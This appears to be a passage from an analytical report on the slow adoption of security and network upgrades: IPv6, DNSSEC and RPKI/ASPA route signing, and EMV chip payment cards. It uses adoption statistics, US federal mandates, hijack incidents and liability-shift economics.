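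The IPv6 share among Google's own users is higher, but its growth has also slowed. It passed 40% on 30 April 2022, up from 35% a year earlier (Ford, 2022, *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone*). It reached 49.56% in June 2025, slipped back, and then passed 50% on 28 March 2026, at 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). Growth since April 2022 has averaged about 2.6 percentage points a year, roughly half the gain of the year before.

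APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes most of the gap between Google's 50% and APNIC Labs' 42% to how the two organisations weight countries. Google counts whoever uses its services, while APNIC Labs weights each country by its number of internet users. Their figures for individual countries generally agree. Neither figure measures all traffic. IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at the Seattle and Amsterdam exchanges, the network engineer Randy Bush notes in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026). But exchanges undercount IPv6, because the largest video and content companies, which have adopted it, deliver popular material from copies inside internet providers' own networks, bypassing the exchanges.

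Huston (2025) writes in *What's going on with IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the transition could take more than five years. A straight line through APNIC Labs' figures from 2020 to 2024 reaches 100% in late 2045, fifty years after the first specification. Huston uses this line to illustrate the current pace, not to model what companies will do.

### Why India moved and Spain did not

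Ford puts IPv6 use at 73% in France, 72% in India and 65% in Saudi Arabia, but at 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. Part of the difference comes from when companies built their networks. Older providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted a return on it. Newcomers such as India's Jio had no old network, and APNIC argues that IPv6 can lower the total cost of building a new one. India also had few IPv4 addresses. Its organisations hold 0.03 per inhabitant, compared with 4.67 in the United States.

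Scarcity of IPv4 addresses alone would not predict the rest of the ranking. France has 1.26 IPv4 addresses per inhabitant and Spain only 0.68, yet France ranks far ahead. Africa's registry holds just 3% of the world's IPv4 addresses, and most African countries have hardly any IPv6. Egypt's network operators support IPv6 and announce nearly all of the country's IPv6 addresses to the rest of the internet, but few Egyptians use one.

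China is the main exception to the idea that only new networks adopt IPv6 quickly. Its IPv6 share rose from 32% at the start of 2024 to 54% at the end of 2025, long after its large providers had built their IPv4 networks. China had announced a goal of running the world's largest IPv6 network by the end of 2025. State direction probably contributed to the rise, but the adoption figures cannot show how much.

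### Twenty years of US mandates

The White House budget office has three times ordered federal agencies to adopt IPv6. Its 2005 memorandum required them to enable IPv6 on their main internal networks by June 2008. Congress's audit office, GAO (2006), found that in April 2006 ten of the 24 major agencies had no IPv6 policies or means of enforcing them.

In 2010 the budget office gave agencies until September 2012 to support IPv6 on public services such as websites and email, and until September 2014 to support it in internal software that connects to public servers. Four days before the first deadline, 11% of 1,498 federal domains had working IPv6 and 54% showed no progress, according to CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline*. Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support* reports that only 10 of 1,565 domains passed a stricter test around that time, which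 checked name servers, email and websites together. Agencies faced no legal penalty for missing the deadline. Cablefax's *Feds Fail To Hit Self-Designated IPv6 Deadline* notes that the work was feasible, since a few agencies had already met the 2014 requirement as well.

The third memorandum, M-21-07, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (2020), was much more ambitious. Russell Vought, then the budget office's director, abandoned dual stack as too complex to maintain. He told agencies to run 20% of their networked equipment without IPv4 by the end of September 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by September 2025. He also asked agencies that had missed the 2012 and 2014 deadlines to finish that work as soon as possible. The Department of Commerce, which maintains the government's IPv6 testing programme, promised to phase out IPv4 on all its systems by the 2025 deadline.

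By October 2025 no agency had announced that it had reached 80%, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force. This is only indirect evidence that none had reached it, but a successful agency would have had good reason to publicise the result. The target counted only machines that had stopped using the old system, so an agency could run IPv6 on every machine and still score zero if it kept the old system running too. Nearly half of government domains met the easier standard of having IPv6 at all by January 2025, according to Commerce Department data reported in FedTech's *How to Prepare Government Networks for IPv6* (2025). That was a large rise from 11%, but it took twelve years and left agencies at about the same level as US internet users generally.

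The Defense Department had the least need to hurry because it held about 300 million IPv4 addresses, more than any other organisation, and expected its unused reserve to last until 2030. GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2020) reports that the department stopped two earlier transitions over security worries and, in the first case, a lack of trained staff. In its third attempt, it had completed six of the 18 steps due by March 2020. Officials told the auditors that the deadlines had seemed reasonable until they started the work. The department had set the deadlines without an inventory of its equipment or an estimate of the cost, which a contractor later put at $558 million for 2023 to 2030.

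Purchasing rules have probably achieved more than the deadlines. Since December 2009, federal buyers have had to require IPv6 capability in new networked equipment unless an agency's chief information officer grants a waiver. At a 2026 meeting of ARIN, the North American address registry, one of the registry's advisers said that the government now rejects bids from vendors that cannot show this capability. Vendors without it therefore risk losing federal sales, and agencies gain IPv6 support as they replace old equipment. But the rule doesn't ensure that agencies use IPv6. According to an HSToday article, some supposedly capable systems could carry IPv6 traffic, but the security and monitoring tools around them were still designed around IPv4.

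### What breaks when IPv4 goes

The best account of finishing the move from IPv4 to IPv6 comes from ESnet, the network that links the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. ESnet has run IPv6 since 2004 and has removed IPv4 from the network it uses to manage its equipment. Staff on two floors of its office building have worked without IPv4 for nearly six years, according to ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026). When they visit a website that has only IPv4, a translator at the edge of the network converts the traffic.

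Turning IPv4 off exposed faults in software, hardware, documentation and tools. Dual stack had hidden them because devices silently fall back to IPv4 when their IPv6 connection fails. ESnet's engineers could then ask suppliers for specific repairs, and their experience led to a proposed revision of the standard rules for how a device chooses among its addresses. Similar faults persist elsewhere. IPv6 requires the sender to split data that is too large for part of the route, and Huston found that networks lost the resulting fragments for 1% of users tested in India, 20% in Japan and 76% in China.

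ESnet now also runs a data centre without IPv4, where its staff maintain a single set of security policies. Running both IPv4 and IPv6 requires two sets of firewall rules, which gives administrators more chances to make a mistake. An HSToday article argues that running both doubles the attack surface, but this overstates the risk, since many attacks target software that works the same way over either system. ESnet's success shows that a specialist network with expert staff and decades of practice can remove IPv4. An ordinary agency or company would need to hire or train such staff first.

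### Was waiting reasonable?

Huston, writing for APNIC, attributes the slow pace to limited need rather than short-sightedness. Users and services now find each other by domain name, and TLS confirms that a named site is genuine, so the kind of address used matters little. If the internet can manage for thirty years without a unique address for every device, restoring unique addresses may not be worth the expense. APNIC's 2026 article adds that it made commercial sense for providers that had invested in IPv4 to get full use from it.

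This argument is persuasive for a provider with plenty of addresses, because in most years adding IPv6 would have cost money and brought in no customers. It is a weaker defence of the result for everyone else. New companies must buy or rent addresses, while older ones received generous allocations. A website that blocks an abusive address may also shut out innocent people who share it. Two devices behind NAT usually need somebody else's server to reach each other, which favours the large companies that run such servers. Most of these problems fall on people who had no say in the decision to wait.

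Inder Monga, ESnet's director, expects AI to make the workaround fail. In *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter*, Monga and Buraglio (2026) argue that only IPv6 can cope with the coming number of AI agents. Monga cites a prediction of 100 agents per person by 2035. But the number of simultaneous connections will matter more than the number of agents, because many agents can run on one machine and share its address. NAT also works best when the device behind it starts the connection, as happens when an agent calls a tool by its domain name.

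Huston agrees that NAT cannot absorb growth forever, but he does not conclude that IPv6 will win. His guess, which he calls cynical, is that the internet will break up into separate networks with no common address system, perhaps grouped around the big content companies' servers.

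## DNSSEC and RPKI: signing the internet's names and routes

When someone opens a website, the Domain Name System (DNS) turns the site's name into an IP address. Networks then decide where to send the data using BGP announcements, which list the addresses each network carries. Neither system originally verified this information, so an attacker could supply a false address for a name, and any network could announce addresses that belonged to another. DNSSEC adds signatures to names, and the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds them to routes. Both became usable worldwide at nearly the same time, with the DNS root signed since July 2010 and the regional address registries issuing RPKI certificates from 2011. By late 2026, about 70% of routes had a valid signed record, but only about 7% of domains had working signatures.

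### How a signed name works

Most devices send their DNS queries to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver starts at the root, which directs it to the registry for .com or .se, which directs it to the domain's own servers. With DNSSEC, whoever runs those servers creates a key and signs the domain's records with it. The domain's owner passes a fingerprint of the key to the registrar, the company that sold the name. The registrar passes it to the registry, which signs it with its own key, and the root signs a fingerprint of the registry's key in the same way. A resolver that has the root's key can therefore check the whole chain.

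When a domain has no signatures, the resolver accepts the answer as before. When a domain should have valid signatures but doesn't, the resolver withholds the answer and reports a general server error, so the user cannot reach the site. But Huston reports in APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) that in more than a third of cases the device then asks another resolver, and if that one does not check signatures, the user may still get the false answer.

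### How a signed route works

In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing itself as the route to some of YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smallest block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's, so YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

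With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), usually through its registry's website. The ROA lists which network may announce the block and the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* sorts routes into the three possible outcomes: "valid" if the route matches a ROA, "invalid" if a ROA covers the addresses but the network or block size is wrong, and "not found" if no ROA covers the addresses. A network that enforces the check drops invalid routes and accepts the others.

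A network that also rejected routes without a ROA would lose about a third of the internet's routes. James Bensley wrote on the mailing list of NANOG, a North American group of network operators, that operators were years away from that step because more than 95% of routes would first need a ROA (NANOG, 2026).

### Signing and checking today

The overall DNSSEC rates below come from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), and Whisper Security counted signatures under generic endings such as .com. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) reports RPKI figures from NIST's monitor, and IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) gives a later count. The two figures on checking come from an APNIC presentation and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which relays a measurement of individual networks.

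| Activity | What the figure covers | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC signing | Domains | 7% | 2025 | APNIC |
| DNSSEC signing | 209 million generic domains | 4.7% | 2025 | Whisper Security |
| DNSSEC checking | User queries through a checking resolver | 36% | 2025 | APNIC |
| RPKI signing | IPv4 routes | 61.7% | April 2026 | Gorman |
| RPKI signing | All routes | 70.3% | September 2026 | IPinfo |
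| RPKI checking | Dropping of invalid routes, worldwide | 26.6% | early 2026 | APNIC |
| RPKI checking | Networks with full protection | 12.3% | July 2026 report | Ipregistry |

DNSSEC adoption is usually reported as the rate of signature checking. CircleID objects that this mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider uses, whereas the 7% signing rate reflects what domain owners have done. That 7% is an average, and APNIC Labs cites reports of rates from 0% to 60% under individual top-level domains. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. Only 0.54% were protected all the way to the device that made the query, partly because few devices request signatures.

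The network-monitoring company Kentik reported that RPKI signing passed half of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. Signing then grew by only three or four percentage points a year, reaching 54.0% of all routes in September 2025, before growing by 16 points in the following year. On the logistic curve, the growth rate r rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.7.

### Why routes overtook names

Checking signatures is more common than signing in DNSSEC, but less common in RPKI. Part of the reason is that many more people must act to sign domain names than to sign routes. The .com registry lists 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domains, which implies a total of about 380 million. The routing system has about 88,000 networks, and a few of them hold very large numbers of addresses.

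China shows how quickly adoption can rise when it depends on a few organisations. From April 2026 its national registry published ROAs for the country's big internet providers, and China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% within months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The number of entries that other networks derive from the registry's ROAs grew from 2,336 to 95,535 between 1 April and 20 July. Measured by addresses, China accounted for almost 60% of the worldwide gain in coverage in the year to September. Coverage in the rest of the world rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than the year before.

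Checking routes is also effective when only some networks do it, because a route normally has to pass through large networks to reach distant ones. If the large networks drop an invalid route, the small ones behind them never receive it. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reaches 596 of the routers that feed public route collectors and a typical route without a ROA reaches 595, but a typical invalid route reaches only two. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of filtering, since some invalid routes are stray announcements that might not have travelled far anyway. Kentik estimates a smaller effect, with invalid routes rarely reaching more than a third of the internet.

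Protection remains uneven. APNIC put the dropping rate for invalid routes at 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a fraudster who used forged identity documents to persuade a multinational provider to carry hijacked routes. The routes spread widely because too few networks checked them.

A network now benefits considerably from signing its routes, even if it acts alone. The signature takes effect at every large network that already checks routes, and a small network gains from its provider's filtering without installing anything. With DNSSEC, signing a domain helps only with users whose resolvers check signatures, and a resolver that starts checking protects its users only on signed domains. If the rates of checking and signing were independent, both conditions would hold for about 2.5% of user-domain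 pairs (0.36 × 0.07). In the critical-mass model, each new DNSSEC adopter therefore gains little.

Signing mistakes can also take their owners offline. When a major US internet provider first turned on DNSSEC checking, a fault in NASA's keys made nasa.gov unreachable for its customers. The provider had to choose between turning the checks off and maintaining a list of exceptions by hand. Routes carry the same risk, and a wrong ROA once cut North Korea off the internet. But owners need to change a ROA mainly when they change their routes, and a missing ROA only returns the route to "not found". DNSSEC adds continuing work, including key changes, to a service that many owners set up once and forget.

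The benefits of RPKI were also easier to see. Route hijacks take well-known services offline, while the forged DNS answers that DNSSEC was designed to stop are a relatively obscure attack. HTTPS certificates had already given site owners a substitute for much of the protection DNSSEC offers.

### What registries can change

A registry can remove much of the work of DNSSEC. In the manual process, the domain's owner copies the key's fingerprint into a registrar's form and must repeat this whenever the key changes, and a mistake can take the domain offline. The registries for Sweden (.se), Switzerland (.ch), the Czech Republic (.cz) and several other countries collect new key details automatically from the domain's servers. The Swedish and Dutch registries have also given registrars a discount for signed names, so registrars that run their customers' DNS servers have a reason to sign all of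 those customers' names by default.

Most countries with automation have high rates of both signing and checking, according to APNIC. This does not show how much automation or discounts contributed, because the registries that tried them were often already enthusiastic about DNSSEC. Registries for generic domains such as .com cannot automate without approval from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names. Small differences between the national systems have delayed a common set of rules.

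Registries already let address holders sign routes through their websites, and Gorman attributes the growth to outreach and service providers' requirements. ARIN, the North American registry, offers RPKI only for addresses covered by a registry agreement, so some holders must sign one first. The US Defense Department has no ROAs for its routed addresses. It holds 26% of the world's unprotected IPv4 addresses, according to IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026).

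### Which design did a 2006 simulation favour?

Before RPKI existed, Chan and colleagues used their simulation of network adoption to compare several ways of securing BGP. They measured a network's security as the share of its traffic that a single attacker elsewhere could not divert:

s_a = Σ(w_r · s_r) / Σ w_r

Here w_r is the traffic on each route r that passes through network a, and s_r is the probability that the route survives an attacker at a random position. The benefit of adopting a design was the resulting rise in s_a. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted full-path signing first, the cost threshold was 0.023, so at costs near that threshold, a network would adopt the design if doing so secured an extra 2.3% of its traffic.

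The designs differed in how close an attacker had to be to succeed. Suppose a network is d steps from the true owner of some addresses and m steps from an attacker, and chooses the shorter path. Without protection, the attacker can claim to own the addresses and succeeds if m < d. If the network and the owner both use an origin check, the attacker must pretend to be next to the owner, which adds a step, so the attack works only if m + 1 < d. Authenticating the first step beyond the owner as well changes the condition to m + 2 < d. Full-path signing can force the attacker to claim an even longer path, but only as far as an unbroken chain of adopters extends from the owner.

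The origin check was the least likely to spread at any given cost. If attackers could read BGP messages anywhere on the internet, authenticating one extra step did almost as well as full-path signing, because early adopters rarely form long chains. If attackers could read only the messages sent to them, which Chan and colleagues consider more realistic, full-path signing could spread at about ten times the cost at which the origin check could. Starting with the largest networks worked much better than starting with even ten times as many US government or university networks.

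Networks have since done nearly the opposite of what the ranking suggests. The IETF published BGPsec, a full-path design, in 2017, and Ipregistry describes it as essentially undeployed, while the origin check protects most routes. The most likely reason is cost, because BGPsec requires routers to sign an announcement at every step, whereas an address holder can publish a ROA without changing any routers. Chan and colleagues note that a weaker design can be adopted over a stronger one if it is more than ten times cheaper. Nobody has measured the actual cost ratio, but a tenfold difference is plausible.

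The simulation also assumed an attacker who always forged the most damaging path available, but many real incidents are ordinary mistakes like Pakistan Telecom's, which an origin check stops. It assumed that networks adopt signing and checking together, though real ones can do either alone. The finding about large networks has held up better, because their filtering makes a ROA valuable to everyone else.

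### The unverified path and ASPA

An origin check covers only the last network listed in a route's path, and an attacker can write the rightful owner's number there. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, reconstructs an August 2026 attack that did this to Softaculous, a maker of hosting software. Softaculous used addresses from the hosting company Hetzner, whose ROA covered 65,536 addresses but allowed announcements for blocks as small as 256. The attacker announced one such block with Hetzner's number at the end of the path. The route was therefore valid, and routers preferred it to the route for Hetzner's larger block.

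The attacker then obtained a genuine TLS certificate. Some certificate authorities check control of a domain from several places to catch hijacks, but the small block had no competing route, so enough of the checks reached the attacker to pass validation. Virtualizor's notice, *Security Incident* (2026), confirms that the attacker delivered a malicious software update and that users saw no certificate warning. Madory argues that a stricter ROA would have greatly limited the spread of the false route.

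A newer standard, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), checks the path itself. Each network signs a list of its providers, the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. A proper path climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between equals, and then descends from provider to customer. In a route leak, a small network with two providers passes one provider's routes to the other, so the path descends and then climbs again. The second provider can detect this because the first has not listed the small network as its provider. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the network that caused the leak does not have to take part in ASPA for the leak to be detected.

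ASPA also rates each path as valid, invalid or unknown. Cloudflare (2026) explains that a path is invalid if no chain of authorizations could cover it, and unknown if missing records make it impossible to tell. Networks should treat unknown paths like valid ones, which lets adoption proceed gradually. ASPA would also make it harder to forge a route's origin. If Hetzner had published a list of its providers that left out the network next to it in the false path, a network that received the route from a customer or peer could have rejected it. Routes received from a provider get a looser check because their paths may legitimately go up through providers and then down to customers.

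Figures from the security company Curator show the need for such a check. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of networks causing hijacks fell 38.2% from a year earlier, but the number causing leaks, which ROAs do not catch, fell only 6.4%. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that Curator credits ROAs for the difference. One year's change is weak evidence, but leaks are a reasonable comparison group.

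Networks have started publishing ASPA records before the standard is final. The number of records grew from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) counted 4,136 by 16 November 2026, covering nearly 5% of all networks. All five regional registries promised to support ASPA by the end of 2026 (ARIN, *NRO RPKI Program*, 2025). The IETF working group had reached consensus on the text by August, according to the status page for Azimov and colleagues' draft, but it was still a draft in November. Checking routes against the records may take longer to arrive, since commercial router makers only had plans for it in July (Snijders, *Coordinating ASPA Publication*, 2026).

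### Is DNSSEC worth its cost?

Huston's *What drives technology adoption in the Internet?* (APNIC, 2020) sets out why sceptics see little reason to deploy DNSSEC fully. They argue that it protects against a rare attack, that web certificates already provide most of the protection, and that checking signatures on every device would make lookups slow. Huston adds that a resolver's operator can hardly tell whether checking has kept any customer from being deceived. In 2019, Huston had called DNSSEC largely a failure, but was not yet ready to write it off completely.

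Huston was just as pessimistic about securing routes. In the 2019 article, Huston described every effort to secure BGP as a failure and expected later proposals to fail too. In the 2020 article, Huston doubted that origin checks make hijacking more than marginally harder. Networks have since adopted the checks more widely than Huston expected, although the Softaculous case fits the doubt about determined attackers well. Low adoption in 2019 was therefore a poor guide to RPKI's later adoption, and it may be a poor guide for DNSSEC too.

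DNSSEC's supporters reply that the scepticism grew out of complicated software and fragile maintenance, and that the tools are now much better. They can also point out that certificates are not an independent substitute, because a certificate authority looks up a domain in the DNS before confirming who controls it. A false answer to that lookup can produce a genuine certificate for the wrong person. Since 2026, industry rules have required the authorities to check DNSSEC signatures where a domain has them, so a domain owner who signs gets some protection even if no visitor's resolver checks the signatures.

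DNSSEC would not have protected Softaculous, because the attacker had taken over the correct address. It could help against attacks like those China's network emergency team described in October 2026. The attackers used false routes to divert traffic and altered the DNS answers in it to send users to gambling sites, according to Global Times' *China releases report on multi-province gambling-site redirect attacks*. A resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures would have rejected the altered answers for any signed domain.

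Sceptics of DNSSEC are probably right about small sites whose owners would have to manage keys by hand, because HTTPS already protects against most of the danger and a mistake can take the site offline. Their argument is much weaker where the hosting company and registry handle signing automatically, since the owner does no extra work.

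## Chip payment cards: moving the cost of fraud

Making payment cards more secure required new hardware as well as software. Banks had to replace hundreds of millions of cards, and shops millions of terminals. The new standard, EMV, dates from the 1990s and is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Yet until shortly before 2015, almost all cards issued by US banks had only a magnetic stripe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015). By the end of 2025, 97% of in-person card payments worldwide used a chip, according to EMVCo, which maintains the standard and is owned by six card networks. The networks promoted adoption mainly through a rule that made shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud.

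### Copying a stripe and copying a chip

A magnetic stripe gives every terminal the same data, so a terminal cannot distinguish a copied card from the original. In an attack called skimming, a criminal hides a second reader in the slot of a cash machine or ticket machine, records the data as a customer inserts a card, and writes it onto a blank card.

A payment card's chip and the bank that issued the card share a secret key. For each payment, the terminal sends the chip the date, the amount and a random number, and the chip uses the key to calculate a code from them. The bank does the same calculation and approves the payment only if the codes match. A thief who records one code cannot use it for another payment.

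*EMV: Why Payment Systems Fail* (Anderson and Murdoch, 2014) describes several weaknesses in how banks implemented chip payments. Some cash machines generated predictable "random" numbers, so someone with brief access to a card could collect codes for later use. The most lasting weakness was backward compatibility, because chip cards kept a magnetic stripe to work in old terminals and criminals could still copy it.

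### Why everyone waited

Chip cards gave little protection against fraud unless banks issued them and shops had terminals that could read the chips. This is the critical-mass problem again, except that shops had little reason to buy new terminals even if all their customers carried chip cards, because the issuing bank usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop. A card network needed both banks and shops to invest, but a network that acted alone in forcing the expense on them risked driving them to its rivals.

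Federal rules require each US debit card to work with at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard controlled the chip technology. According to Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, the two companies did not begin licensing the necessary part of it to smaller networks for free until February 2014, after a long dispute and about 20 months before the US deadline.

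### How the liability shift worked

In a liability shift, the card networks set a date after which a different party bears the loss from certain kinds of fraud. These were the US rules for counterfeit cards from 1 October 2015:

| Has the bank issued a chip card? | Can the shop read chips? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bank |
| No | Yes | Bank |
| Yes | No | Shop |
| Yes | Yes | Bank |

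The process starts when a cardholder reports a payment they did not make. If the card network's rules put the loss on the shop, the cardholder's bank issues a chargeback, and the company that processes the shop's card payments takes the money from the shop's account and returns it to the bank. The shop can dispute this and sometimes gets the money back.

The rule gave banks a reason to issue chip cards, because they could then pass fraud losses on to shops that had not upgraded. Each new chip card increased the risk for those shops. The networks did not require anyone to adopt chips. A shop that missed the date faced no penalty except the cost of any fraud, according to *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* on the industry site EMV Connection.

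Hayashi and colleagues' data make it possible to estimate how the shift changed a shop's choice. Before the shift, merchants lost an average of 1.02 basis points of their in-person card sales to fraud (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). In the first year after it, they lost 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop takes $1 million a year in in-person card sales, and that chip terminals would cost $1,500 and last five years, or $300 a year.

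| Illustrative yearly cost of fraud and new terminals | Keep stripe terminals | Buy chip terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | $102 | $300 or more |
| After the shift | $924 | $302 |

The shop should wait until after the shift to buy the terminals. With the same terminal costs, a shop with sales below about $325,000 should wait even after the shift. So should a restaurant with sales of $1 million, because restaurants lost only 2.99 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and the terminals would save it $298 a year.

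Adoption roughly followed this logic. In the first year, chips handled 46% of in-person sales by value at grocery stores and 32% at department stores, where losses on stripe payments were highest, but only 13% at restaurants. The share was 1% at petrol stations, which the networks had temporarily exempted. Petrol pumps are also unusually expensive to replace, so the exemption may not fully explain the low share. The data cover about 30% of the relevant payments and are not fully representative.

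### Britain in 2005 and the United States in 2015

UK banks began the rollout in October 2003, and liability shifted on 1 January 2005. That week a payment-software company, Retail Logic, visited almost 500 outlets and found fewer than half ready, according to Pinsent Masons' *Most UK retailers missed Chip & PIN deadline*. From 14 February 2006, customers in shops with the new terminals had to enter a PIN instead of signing. About 90% of tills could accept PINs by then, according to a retail trade group quoted in The Independent's *One in 10 British tills will fail to meet chip and PIN*, but many of the remaining shops had decided not to upgrade yet.

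The US networks announced their October 2015 date in 2011 and 2012. They gave fuel pumps until October 2017 because replacing them was expensive and complex, and later postponed that date to October 2020.

Many of the adoption figures come from interested parties. APACS, the UK banks' payments association, supplied the counts of tills in Finextra's *Apacs* (2006) and Security World Market (2007). Visa supplied the counts of US shops, which appear in PYMNTS, Visa (2017) and Visa (2019). The shares of payments come from the US central bank, in Federal Reserve (2018) and a 2025 briefing by the Kansas City Fed, one of its regional banks.

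| Date | Share using chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2006 | 87% of tills | Finextra, from APACS |
| UK, January 2007 | 98% of tills | Security World Market, from APACS |
| US, end of 2016 | 39% of merchant locations | PYMNTS, from Visa |
| US, December 2017 | 59% of storefronts | Visa |
| US, June 2019 | 80% of storefronts | Visa |
| US, 2015 | 3.2% of in-person card spending | Federal Reserve |
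| US, 2016 | 26.4% of in-person card spending | Federal Reserve |
| US, 2022 | nearly 90% of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments | Kansas City Fed |

Two years after the shift, UK shops were well ahead of US shops in accepting chip cards. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the UK figure counts tills and the US figure counts shops. Large chains have many tills and tended to upgrade early, which raises the UK figure more. APACS also seems to have revised its total number of UK tills, from about 977,000 implied by its 2006 figures to about 918,000 implied by its 2007 figures. The smaller total accounts for roughly half of the rise from 87% to 98% in the share of tills upgraded.

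In the United States, the chip's share of payments grew at a logistic rate r of about 0.8 between 2015 and 2022, close to the rate for HTTPS in Chrome. Growth was much faster in the first year than in the rest of the period.

### What happened to fraud

UK banks' figures show that counterfeit fraud took years to fall permanently. The losses below for 2004 to 2008 come from the trade magazine Electronic Payments International, those for 2010 from PYMNTS, and those for later years from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Remote purchases are those made online, by phone or by post.

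| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Anderson and Murdoch blame the rise in counterfeiting up to 2008 partly on the new system. Customers had used their PINs only at cash machines. Once they also entered them in shops, criminals who tampered with a shop's terminal could record both the PIN and the card data. Most UK chips held a full copy of the stripe data, so the criminals could make stripe cards and withdraw cash with them. They often used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips, and UK Finance credits the later fall in losses partly to those countries adopting them. Britain's banks therefore kept losing money to counterfeiting while other countries delayed, even after replacing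 nearly all their own cards.

The Federal Reserve found that counterfeit fraud in the United States fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016. Visa reports that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% since September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% across all US merchants. The lower figure is a better guide to the overall effect, because some criminals moved to shops without chip terminals. In an early Visa comparison reported by Time, counterfeit transactions fell by more than 18% at five merchants with chip terminals and rose by more than 11% at five without. Petrol stations' losses to fraud also rose, from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points, although liability had not yet shifted there.

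Later figures for debit cards are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed estimates that counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person debit spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but had risen to 9.1 by 2021. On debit networks where cardholders traditionally enter a PIN, it fell from 3.2 to 1.7 between 2015 and 2021. The rate in France and Australia was about 0.1. These estimates do not necessarily conflict with Visa's figures, which stop in 2019 and include credit cards.

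Skimming may explain part of the rebound. The liability shift got shops to buy chip terminals, but cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals can give a copied card a damaged chip, so that even a modern terminal falls back to reading the stripe. The bank generally bears the loss, because the shop has installed a chip terminal.

US banks also mostly left out the PIN, which stops a thief from using a stolen card. On debit networks of the type Visa and Mastercard run, fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. But law professors James Cooper and Todd Zywicki argue, in work summarised by the Mercatus Center, that requiring PINs would probably cost society more than it saved.

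### The objections

Merchants' main complaint is that they had to buy the terminals and then took on more of the fraud losses. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* points out that they bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, even though the fees they pay on each sale are supposed to cover some fraud. The figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant Fraud Losses*, which puts the merchants' share at 38.3% in 2011. Between 2011 and 2023, the banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. But the liability shift cannot explain all of this change, because merchants were already liable for most remote fraud, and remote purchases had grown to almost half of debit spending by 2023.

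Cardholders' share of these losses also rose, from less than 2% to 21.8%, although the shift did not change their liability. The Kansas City Fed noticed the increase in earlier data but could not explain it. The connection is clearer in Britain, where Anderson and Murdoch report that banks often refused refunds when a thief had used the correct PIN, arguing that the customer must have been careless or complicit. As in the cash-machine disputes that Anderson and Moore described, the customer had no good way to prove otherwise.

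The system was also unfair to shops that had tried to comply. A US shop had to have its new terminals certified before they could process chip payments, and many small and medium-sized shops were still waiting for certification when the deadline passed. They had already paid for the equipment but were still liable for counterfeit fraud. Large merchants may have been certified first. Visa eventually offered some relief, which lasted until April 2018. From July 2016, banks could not charge back counterfeit payments under $25, and from October 2016 they had to absorb the loss after ten fraudulent payments on one account.

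The chip gives almost no protection against fraud in remote purchases, where the buyer only types in a card number. APACS said chip and PIN had forced criminals online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005). However, between 2004 and 2008 UK fraud losses on remote purchases rose by £178 million, while losses on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by only £20 million. Growth in online shopping must therefore also have contributed to the rise.

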